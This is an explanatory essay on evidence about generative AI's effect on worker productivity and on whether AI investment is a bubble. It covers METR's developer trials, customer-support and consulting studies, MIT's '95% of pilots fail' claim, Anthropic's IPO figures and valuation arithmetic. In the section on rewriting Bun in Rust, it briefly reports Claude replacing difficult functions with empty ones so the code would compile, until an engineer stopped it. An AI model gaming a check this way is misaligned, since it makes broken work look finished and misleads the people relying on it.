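The study covered only personal accounts, so it missed employees using their company's subscription and programmers using separate coding tools. The true share of work use must have been higher. In Wharton's survey of senior leaders, *GenAI in the Enterprise*, the share using generative AI daily rose from about 10% in 2023 to nearly 50% in 2025.

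### Why use is weak evidence of value

ChatGPT's billion weekly users are good evidence that it does something people want, since they don't use it in the hope of reselling its answers. They are much weaker evidence that it helps people get more done. Most users pay nothing, so a tool that saves them a minute can attract as many people as one that saves an hour. Some employees use AI because their manager expects it. Some gains also cancel out. If every job applicant writes a better letter with AI, the employer has more good letters to read but still fills only one post.

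Users' own estimates of their gains don't settle the matter either. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work increased only 1.4 to 2 times. Both estimates can be true, because a programmer may use AI to build a chart in one hour instead of three, but might not have thought the chart worth building without it. METR (2026) also warns that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. To find out how much time AI saves, researchers need to compare similar work done with and without it.

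### Customer support and office work

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is one of the largest such comparisons. It covers 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. An AI assistant followed each text chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, change or ignore. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those who did not yet.

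Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The gain was about 30% for the least experienced and least skilled agents, whose work also improved in quality. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. During outages, agents who had been using the assistant still worked faster than before they got it, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions.

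The company did not choose at random who got the assistant first, so there is some room for other explanations. But the sample is large, the agents were doing their normal jobs, and a resolved problem is a good measure of what the company wanted from them. Customer support is unusually well suited to an AI assistant, however, because thousands of customers ask similar questions and the model could learn from the agents who answered them best.

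In two 2023 experiments, generative AI made office workers faster and improved their work on some tasks. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave short writing tasks to 453 professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at BCG. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with access to it completed 12% more, worked 25% faster, and produced better results. On a business problem that the researchers designed to mislead the model, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. Today's models might well solve that problem, but users still can't always tell in advance which tasks a model will get wrong.

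### Programmers who thought they were faster

Researchers have tested programming more than any other kind of work, with very different results. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a small web server as quickly as possible. A randomly chosen group could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, and took 56% less time than the others.

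METR's researchers object that hardly anyone's job consists of such tasks, and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers. Other studies followed programmers in real jobs and found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, measured in lines of code or the number of changes submitted. Both measures can rise without any gain in productivity if AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

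Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided both problems in a trial for METR. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could use another tool or none.

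The researchers defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

adjusted for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. The time included any changes that a reviewer asked for. A negative S would mean that AI saved time. The result was +0.19, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. The developers had predicted 76 minutes, and after the trial they still believed that AI had cut the time to 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted about 61 and 62.

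To find out why, the researchers examined 21 possible causes and watched 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, including that the developers knew their projects so well that they needed little help, that the projects were large and complicated, and that the models often got things wrong. The developers spent time reading and testing the models' suggestions and accepted fewer than half of them.

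The study had only 16 developers, fewer than half of whom had used Cursor before, and the plausible range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues wrote that AI might still be useful in other settings and that later models might speed up the same developers. These experienced professionals, working on their own projects, were wrong about whether AI was helping or hindering them. That finding is likely to hold for longer than the 19% slowdown, and it is a good reason to discount surveys such as METR's own.

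### The trial that developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers returned from the first one and 47 joined from a wider range of projects, and together they submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| Developers | Tools from | Time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
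| 10 who returned | Late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new ones | Late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains about posts that reported this as an 18% productivity boost. The posts left out the less impressive result for the new developers and the plausible range, which includes no gain. The arithmetic was also wrong, because someone who needs 18% less time per task can do 22% more tasks in an hour (1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.22).

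METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

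A trial can miss a large gain if developers hold back some of their tasks. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves no time on six of them but cuts the other four to half an hour each, reducing the total from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the six tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the researchers will find no saving.

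For this reason, METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. That seems right, but other problems are harder to correct for. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken, and others said the quality of their code differed with and without AI. The refusals show how much developers value the tools, but they aren't a measure of time saved, because developers in the first trial were also confident of a gain that did not exist.

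In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic published another trial, on learning, in which 52 mostly junior programmers had to use a code library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. AI does not always get in the way of learning, since the customer support agents had learned from their AI assistant. But they still had to read and choose each reply, whereas a programmer can paste in working code without understanding it. An employer who saves time this way may later lack people who can check the code.

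### Half a million lines in 11 days

While METR was struggling to find developers who would work without AI, one engineer used AI for a job his team would not have attempted by hand. Bun is a popular set of tools for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Bun's creator describes moving all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust between May 3 and May 14, 2026. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been making Bun crash.

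Jarred Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes in the result without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. The first full version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies then divided among themselves.

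Sumner watched for mistakes in the process and changed the instructions when he found one. At one stage, Claude was replacing difficult functions with empty ones to make the code compile. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the replacements stopped within hours. He merged the new code once it passed Bun's whole existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks.

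The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. If each cost an employer $250,000, that comes to $750,000, between four and five times as much. The rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and corrected 128 from the old version. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer, so the new Bun was already running on customers' machines.

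This is excellent evidence that an engineer with an unreleased model can finish in 11 days the kind of rewrite that companies usually avoid because it takes so long. It is weak evidence of how often that would happen. Nobody did the same rewrite without AI for comparison, so the year of work is an estimate, and the developers in METR's trial had made bad estimates about much smaller tasks. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. And people write articles about projects that succeed, so a collection of such articles would not show how many similar projects failed.

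The job also suited AI unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and the tests could check the result automatically, as Lean does with a proof. A team designing a new product has neither advantage. Sumner had also written the first version of Bun himself, so he could recognise a bad translation. It will take years to find out whether the new code is cheap to maintain, as it did with DEC's expert systems.

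The comparison with three engineers is also slightly misleading because Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on a rewrite and would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. Bun's users therefore gained a more stable program, but the company did not save three engineers' salaries.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA at MIT, is the most quoted evidence against generative AI at work. It states that 95% of organisations were getting no return from the $30–40 billion spent on generative AI. Fortune (2025) reported that about 5% of pilot programmes achieved rapid revenue growth and the vast majority stalled.

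The figure is based on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced projects. Fortune instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. The NANDA researchers did not examine company accounts. They call their figures "directionally accurate" and note that organisations may have defined success differently.

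The 95% comes from a chart and covers only AI tools built for a specific task. Of the organisations in the sample, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. So 80% of the organisations are counted as failures in the headline although they never ran a pilot, including 40% that had never considered these tools. Among those that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, the chart shows 50% running a pilot and 40% succeeding, or four in five of those that ran one.

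Success was also defined in more than one way. In the summary, the 5% are pilots "extracting millions in value", but a few lines later they are tools that reached production. According to a note under the chart, a tool succeeded if users or executives had reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. By that standard, a tool that saved every employee ten minutes a day could count as a failure because nobody had traced the saving to profit. As BigDATAwire points out, this can make a modest return look like no return.

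Some pilots would also have counted as failures only because of when the study was done. The researchers collected their material between January and June 2025 and found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use, so many pilots that later worked would still have been unfinished.

The sample was also small. If the chart is based on the 52 organisations, 5% of them is about three. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 16%. This sample was not random, since the leaders who filled in the survey were industry conference attendees.

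According to the same report, tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built internally about 33%, which does not fit the headline. Any mixture of the two groups would have a success rate between 33% and 67%, well above one in four and far above one in twenty. However, the table with these figures is headed "% of Deployments", so they may be shares of the successful projects rather than success rates.

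NANDA also develops software that lets AI agents work together. The report concludes that pilots fail because the tools do not learn or remember, and it recommends systems like NANDA's, which it includes among its examples. The researchers therefore had a stake in this conclusion, though that doesn't make the findings false.

Some of the report's other findings suggest that workers and companies did benefit from generative AI. Workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. Some companies said they saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending contracts for outsourced customer service and document processing. The report is reasonable evidence that many companies struggled in early 2025 to fit specialised AI tools into their work, but it doesn't show that 95% of projects lost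 money, and it doesn't cover the tools of late 2026.

### From faster tasks to better companies

Larger surveys also find that few companies have noticed much effect. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of 1,993 people in 105 countries, 88% said their organisation used AI, but 61% reported no effect on its overall profit. In *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026), Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, and more than 80% reported no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

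Executives' impressions can be as unreliable as programmers', but a small effect is plausible because the executives in that survey used AI for only about an hour and a half a week. That is less than 4% of a 40-hour week, so even if AI doubled their speed during those hours, they would get less than 4% more done.

A second reason is that speeding up one step leaves the others as slow as before. If a task makes up a share f of a project's time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole project becomes

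1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a new feature, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. Tripling the speed of coding, as METR's respondents said AI had done, makes the whole release only 1.25 times as fast. With infinitely fast coding it would still be only 1.43 times as fast. If reviewers have more code to read, the gain is smaller still. Dubach makes the same point on his blog, citing findings from DORA, a research programme at Google, that link AI use to more frequent releases but also to less stable software.

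Some companies do report large gains. According to BCG, organisations that capture at least 75% of the value they expected from AI, and have at least five uses in operation, get more than 2.5 times as much value as their peers. This comparison is nearly circular, because BCG picked the leading group partly by how much value it captured. The leaders also spend about 14% of their AI budget on training and supporting staff, compared with 8% in the wider sample. Training may well help, but a company whose AI projects are already succeeding also has more reason to train people to use them. BCG also sells advice on how to do such training.

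### What national statistics can show

If AI made workers much more productive, output per hour should eventually rise across the whole economy. In *OpenAI says weekly users top 900 million as AI reshapes work*, Lagonsin (April 2026) reported on a discussion in which economists said that AI's rapid adoption was not yet fully visible in figures for productivity, GDP or employment. OpenAI's chief economist also described a gap between heavy use of AI and unclear signals in labour statistics.

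American output per hour grew by roughly 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in most of the 2010s. But productivity growth varies a lot from year to year for reasons such as recessions and changes in which industries are hiring, so nobody can tell from the total alone how much AI contributed.

The effect might also be too small to see yet. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Users of AI chatbots said they saved about 3% of their working time, and the records showed no effect on their pay or hours. If half of all workers saved 3% and put all of it into useful work, national productivity would be 1.5% higher. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation in productivity growth.

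The economist Daron Acemoglu forecast in 2024 that even the long-run effect would be small. His method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* is to multiply two numbers:

gain in productivity = (share of tasks AI takes over or assists) × (average saving on those tasks).

Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, but that using it would be profitable within ten years for only 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. He took an average labour cost saving of 27% from early experiments, including the customer support study. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so the saving in total cost per task was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade.

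The multiplication is sound, but both inputs are based on what models could do in about 2023. If AI affected 20% of tasks profitably and saved 30% of their cost, the same formula would give 6%. Models can now do many tasks that his 4.6% left out, including much longer programming projects, so the forecast looks too low. It also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, whose value is much harder to estimate.

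Productivity statistics also miss most of what people do with ChatGPT, since nearly three-quarters of messages on personal accounts are unrelated to paid work. GDP mainly counts things that people buy. Someone who gets a free exercise plan from ChatGPT and stops paying a trainer may be better off, yet measured output falls. National Review quotes Chatterji and colleagues' view that the effect outside work is "on a similar scale and possibly larger". They are right that economists should count this effect, but their claim about its size is a guess because they measured messages rather than benefits.

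### The argument from electric motors

Optimists explain the weak statistics by comparing generative AI to electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electricity took about 40 years to transform American factories. The first public power stations opened in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and they reached half only around 1920. Factory productivity then grew unusually fast during the 1920s.

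Before electricity, a factory's steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried its power down to each machine. Machines had to stand near the shaft, often on several floors, and the shaft kept turning even if only one machine was in use. The first factories to buy electric motors mostly used one large motor to turn the same shaft, and saved little. The big gains came after engineers gave every machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required a new factory, which few owners wanted to build while the old one still made money.

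Productivity gains from computers were also slow to appear. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the late 1990s, after companies had reorganised their supply chains and shops around computers.

On this argument, a company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like the factory owner with one big motor. Reorganising can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose 100 people at a firm produce 100 units a year, and ten of them then spend a year redesigning how the firm works. Output falls to 90, although nobody has become less capable. If the new system then lets all 100 people produce 120 units a year, the firm recovers the lost output in six months. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the "productivity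 J-curve".

The argument is plausible because people can look for the cause it depends on, and the arithmetic of a software release shows why faster coding alone achieves so little. But economists chose electricity and computers as examples after both had succeeded. Supporters of business blockchain also asked for patience, and the gains never came. For the first few years, people can't tell from the statistics whether a technology's benefits are late or small.

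### How the delay argument could fail

The argument can be tested on companies that have already reorganised. If it is right, firms that have redesigned their work around AI should pull ahead of similar firms that only bought subscriptions, and new firms designed around AI from the start should do better still. If careful comparisons keep finding no difference several years after the redesign, we should not expect gains from other firms reorganising later. BCG's survey can't provide such a comparison because it did not follow matched firms from before they changed.

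The gains should also grow with experience. METR estimated a 19% slowdown for all 16 developers in its first trial and an 18% speedup for the ten who returned for the second. This change fits the prediction, but the groups differ, the change could reflect better models rather than better habits, and the second estimate is unreliable. If later trials found that individual workers gained little even with good tools and plenty of practice, there would be no hidden benefit to realise by reorganising.

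A fair test also needs a deadline. Factory owners had to put up new buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors, while companies can start using a new model within days and change much of their office work without building anything. Retraining staff, changing contracts and deciding who is responsible for mistakes still take years, but there is little reason to expect them to take 40. Someone who expects delayed gains could predict, for example, that firms that reorganise around AI by the end of 2026 will, by 2030, have raised output per hour by at least 5% more than similar firms that did not. A difference close to zero would count heavily against the argument.

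## Is the investment in AI a bubble, and would a crash show that the technology does not work?

People who invest in AI can lose money even if it makes companies more productive, because they may pay more than future earnings justify. Nobody knows those earnings, but one can compare what AI companies have promised to spend with what customers pay them now, and work out how fast sales would have to grow to close the gap.

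### Spending and debt

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together these plans total as much as $740 billion, much of it for data centres and chips. A Goldman Sachs model that Wang and Chen cite puts AI-related capital spending at about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. Some estimates for 2026 exceed $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

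Those four companies can pay for much of this out of profits from advertising, shopping and software. Others have to borrow. CoreWeave, a former crypto miner, borrows to buy chips and rents them out. In *Is CoreWeave's Very Bad Week the Beginning of the End*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) wrote in October that the interest rate on its long-term debt had passed 16%, twice the rate at which he counts bonds as junk. In *The AI Bubble*, Baker (2026) wrote that Oracle's bonds also had junk-level yields by late November, because Oracle has no other hugely profitable business to support its data centres.

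Some obligations don't appear as debt. A company that signs a 15-year lease on a data centre must pay the rent whether or not it needs the building, much as it would have to repay a loan, but it doesn't list the rent among its debts until the lease begins. The investor Ruchir Sharma estimates that such hidden debts will grow by about $3 trillion over the next ten years, according to Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese summary of his essay in Foreign Affairs. He expects rising long-term interest rates to end the boom, since companies that must keep borrowing could no longer afford to.

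### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had about $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It therefore spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI is still a private company, so these figures come from news reports.

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives these figures from the filing:

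| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 had been only $1.4 billion. Anthropic blamed the new loss mainly on computing power it had rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. The expenses also include $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The operating loss in 2025 was more than $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

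Headlines reported much larger losses of $80 billion for the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Most of each loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and may exchange the loan for ten shares. If the share price rises from $10 to $50, the note is worth $500, and the company records a $400 loss although it has paid out no cash. But Tully (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of the year, and that it spent only $482 million on equipment.

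The risk lies in Anthropic's purchase commitments, which came to $895.4 billion by November, nearly all for computing. It expected to incur almost half of that by the end of 2030. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. At the third quarter's pace, revenue would be $67.8 billion a year, and computing bills alone would take all of it. About $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions or comes with a right to cancel, but much of the rest is fixed. Tully calculated from the first version of the filing that Anthropic could not cancel $441 billion of $630 billion in contracts (70%), even if it never used the capacity.

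Anthropic can pay its bills for now, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its sales must keep growing quickly for it to pay later bills without raising more money.

### How a supplier finances its own customer

Some of the industry's sales come from companies that got the money from their suppliers. This is circular financing. With invented figures, it works like this:

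1. A chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer and receives shares.
2. The developer spends the $10 billion on the chip maker's chips.
3. The chip maker records $10 billion in sales. The chips cost $3 billion to make, so it also records a $7 billion profit.
4. Investors see the higher profit and bid up the chip maker's shares. At 15 times profit, the deal adds $105 billion to its market value.
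5. The chip maker finds it easier to raise money for the next such deal, and the developer can point to its new chips when it asks other investors for funds.

The chip maker got its $10 billion back, so it has $3 billion less cash than when it started, and it owns part of the developer. If the developer finds enough paying customers, those shares may be worth $10 billion or more, and the profit was real. If the developer fails, the chip maker has given away chips that cost it $3 billion, and the investors who added $105 billion to its value were wrong.

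Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and supply it with computing power. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* flagged this conflict of interest in June. Inter Capital counts about $145 billion in contracts between Anthropic and three suppliers, Amazon, Google and SpaceX. The SpaceX contract costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so its full value of up to $45 billion is not guaranteed. Nvidia has invested in start-ups and financed computing deals on such a scale that critics compare it to a bank.

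Suppliers in many industries help customers pay, and this doesn't make the sales fake. Carmakers, for example, lend to car buyers. But car buyers repay the loans from their wages, while an AI developer has to repay its backers from sales, so it matters how much of its revenue comes from customers outside the circle. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year by October 2026, up from 950 a year earlier. This is good evidence that much of its revenue comes from outside, but some of those customers are probably start-ups spending investors' money, and they would have to cut back if that money stopped.

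Circular deals also make a fall steeper. If the developer in the example can't raise more money, it stops buying chips, the chip maker's sales fall, and the chip maker has less to invest in other developers, which then stop buying too. Makers of telecom equipment learned this around 2001, when phone companies they had lent money to went bankrupt.

### The falls of November and December

In April 2026, Fortune (2026) suggested that Wall Street's enthusiasm for AI had faded, and a chief investment officer agreed that the bubble might have burst without anyone noticing. Nvidia's stock then rose to a new peak in October, so the bubble had not yet burst.

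EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) reports that in the next fall, Nvidia's shares lost more than 29% between the end of October and November 20, despite strong quarterly results. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lost his job but has since returned to it.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, in the middle of this. The company had sold them at $83 each and raised $93.5 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering. That price valued it near the bottom of the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion range that The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) had given two weeks earlier. The shares closed up 17% at $97.17 on the first day and lost 8% on the second. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 3.7% that Friday, and the Nasdaq 100 finished its worst week since March 2020,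 according to IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026).

The market then partly recovered, with interruptions. Nvidia fell another 7% on November 25, during what ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026) called a volatile stretch of trading. The market rose again in the first days of December, but a fall in AI shares erased the week's gain on Friday, December 4, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year) had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and was nearly 20% below the internal target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within one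 day in Tokyo.

OpenAI's revenue was only part of the bad news that Friday. Nvidia fell 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. A day earlier, senators had questioned Huang about advanced chips that ended up in China. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% on Friday, but the losses were concentrated enough that more of its companies rose than fell, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

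### What a price of 40 times sales requires

After its second day of trading, investors valued Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. Reuters put its total value at $1.6 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive. The multiple is

M = (value of the company) / (yearly sales),

so if the value stays put and M is to fall from 40 to 8, sales must grow by 40/8, or five times. At $1.6 trillion, that means going from about $40 billion a year to $200 billion. Growth of 50% a year would take four years to get there, since 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. Growth of 25% a year would take a little over seven.

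Eight times sales is still a high price. If Anthropic kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, investors would be paying 32 times profit. They would also have earned nothing in those four years, because the example assumes that the share price did not move. For them to earn 10% a year, the company's value would have to rise by 46%, and sales would have to grow 7.3 times for the multiple to reach 8.

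Valuing a fast-growing company on its past sales makes it look more expensive than it is. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's yearly revenue was $68 billion, which lowers its valuation to about 24 times sales. From there, sales need to triple rather than quintuple. They would triple within nine months if they kept growing at the 47% a quarter that Anthropic reported for that quarter, but growth had just slowed from 144%.

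PitchBook (2026), which collects data on private companies, did a fuller calculation when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. It estimated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion in revenue in 2030, and a gross margin of 40% to 50%, to justify that price. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, mainly computing. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the price, a valuation of $1.6 trillion would require roughly $570 billion to $750 billion in 2030. Those would be extraordinary revenues for one company, but Anthropic's sales have already grown twelvefold in a year, so the growth of past companies isn't enough to rule them out.

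### Has the bubble burst?

Three days before Anthropic's listing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that AI investment was a bubble. Marcus, who predicted in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, gave two main reasons in *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026). First, he argued that Nvidia, which he called the "bank" behind the boom, would stop financing its customers after Huang's departure. Second, he thought that no AI company had a technical advantage that rivals couldn't copy, so competition kept prices too low for profits, and unprofitable customers couldn't keep buying chips. He had called the excitement over Oracle's deal with OpenAI "peak bubble" in September 2025, and Oracle's shares had since fallen about 61%.

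That was a good call, and Marcus was also right to expect price wars. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) traces the warning back to 2023. Anthropic's filing offers some support for the price-war prediction, since lower prices and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52% over the previous quarter instead of 47%, so price cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown. Marcus's claim that the companies are still struggling to be profitable fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic. He also doubted that Anthropic could easily sell its shares during a crash, but it then held the largest share sale on record.

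Dean Baker welcomed the fall in AI shares, though he worries about people whose pensions hold them. He thinks a bubble misdirects money, much as a central planner would by funding obsolete factories, and does more damage the longer it lasts. He considers the shares overpriced because AI is cheap. *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) argues that Chinese models, which anyone can download, do the vast majority of what companies want at a fraction of the price. *On the Money* (Baker, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic need at least $1 trillion a year to break even.

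Cheap models are real competition, but Baker goes too far when he writes that almost nobody has any use for the most advanced ones. Customers paid Anthropic $17 billion in one quarter although cheaper models were available. His break-even figure also looks too high for Anthropic. Half of its $895.4 billion in commitments, spread over the four and a quarter years to the end of 2030, is about $105 billion a year. Anthropic has other costs and will probably sign more contracts, but it could cover all of its obligations with far less than $1 trillion.

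James Mackintosh, a columnist at The Wall Street Journal, compared the price falls with those of the dot-com crash. These figures from Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, measure the fall from each company's highest price in the year:

| Company | Fall by the end of 2000 | Fall by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
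| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The average fall is 52% in the first column and 51% in the second. In 2000 the S&P 500 had dropped almost 15% from its high, and in 2026 it was down 12%. The main difference he sees is that the dot-com crash led to a recession, which caused another deep fall in 2001, while no recession had begun in 2026.

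The resemblance is striking, but Mackintosh could only compare companies that still exist, so his list leaves out every dot-com company that went bankrupt. The list also shows that a fall in a company's share price is a poor guide to how it will do later. Nvidia lost 62% in 2000 and later became the most valuable company in the world, while Intel lost about as much and did not return to its peak in the next two decades.

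Others see a correction, in which prices fall to a more reasonable level and the industry carries on. One fund's chief investment officer told Reuters that investors "still believe in AI" but had become more selective about what they would pay. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, cites a November Bank of America survey of fund managers. The share who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points. He takes this as a sign that the market is starting to distinguish spending from results. Stringham runs a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI, so he has reason to hope for this outcome, but his advice against buying AI out of fear of falling behind would reduce his sales.

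A correction and a burst bubble look the same in the first few weeks. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then head of the American central bank, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The Nasdaq index rose another 288% before the crash, according to iTiger's *Don't Fight the AI Bubble. Even Cisco Eventually Won*. Someone who sold $100 of shares after his speech missed a rise to $388, but the same shares were worth about $85 at the low point in 2002.

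### A method for finding bubbles

In a May 2026 paper, Wang and Chen propose looking for bubbles separately in each part of the AI industry, using five kinds of evidence. An analyst would first establish how much of a company's business depends on AI, then estimate the value of its future earnings, check how its share price has moved, measure the hype around it, and calculate whether its spending can pay for itself.

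The test of price movements looks for growth that feeds on itself. In its simplest form, one estimates β in

(change in price) = α + β · (previous price) + random error.

If β is zero, the size of the next change doesn't depend on how high the price already is. If β is 0.1 and α is zero, a price of 100 tends to rise by 10, then by 11, then by about 12. Statisticians call this growth explosive. The test can date a boom while it is happening, but it can't distinguish a bubble from a price rise at a company whose earnings are also growing explosively, as Anthropic's revenue has been.

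The payback test is more informative because it uses physical costs. Spending on data centres pays off if

yearly revenue ≥ C/L + O + r · K,

where C is the cost of the equipment, L the number of years it lasts, O the yearly running cost, r the return that investors and lenders require, and K the money invested. Take a data centre that costs $10 billion, lasts five years, costs $1 billion a year to run, and has backers who want 10%. In the first year it needs 2 + 1 + 1, or $4 billion in revenue. If its backers want 16%, as CoreWeave's lenders did, it needs $4.6 billion. If the chips last only three years, it needs $5.3 billion even at 10%, so a mistake about how long chips last can matter more than expensive debt.

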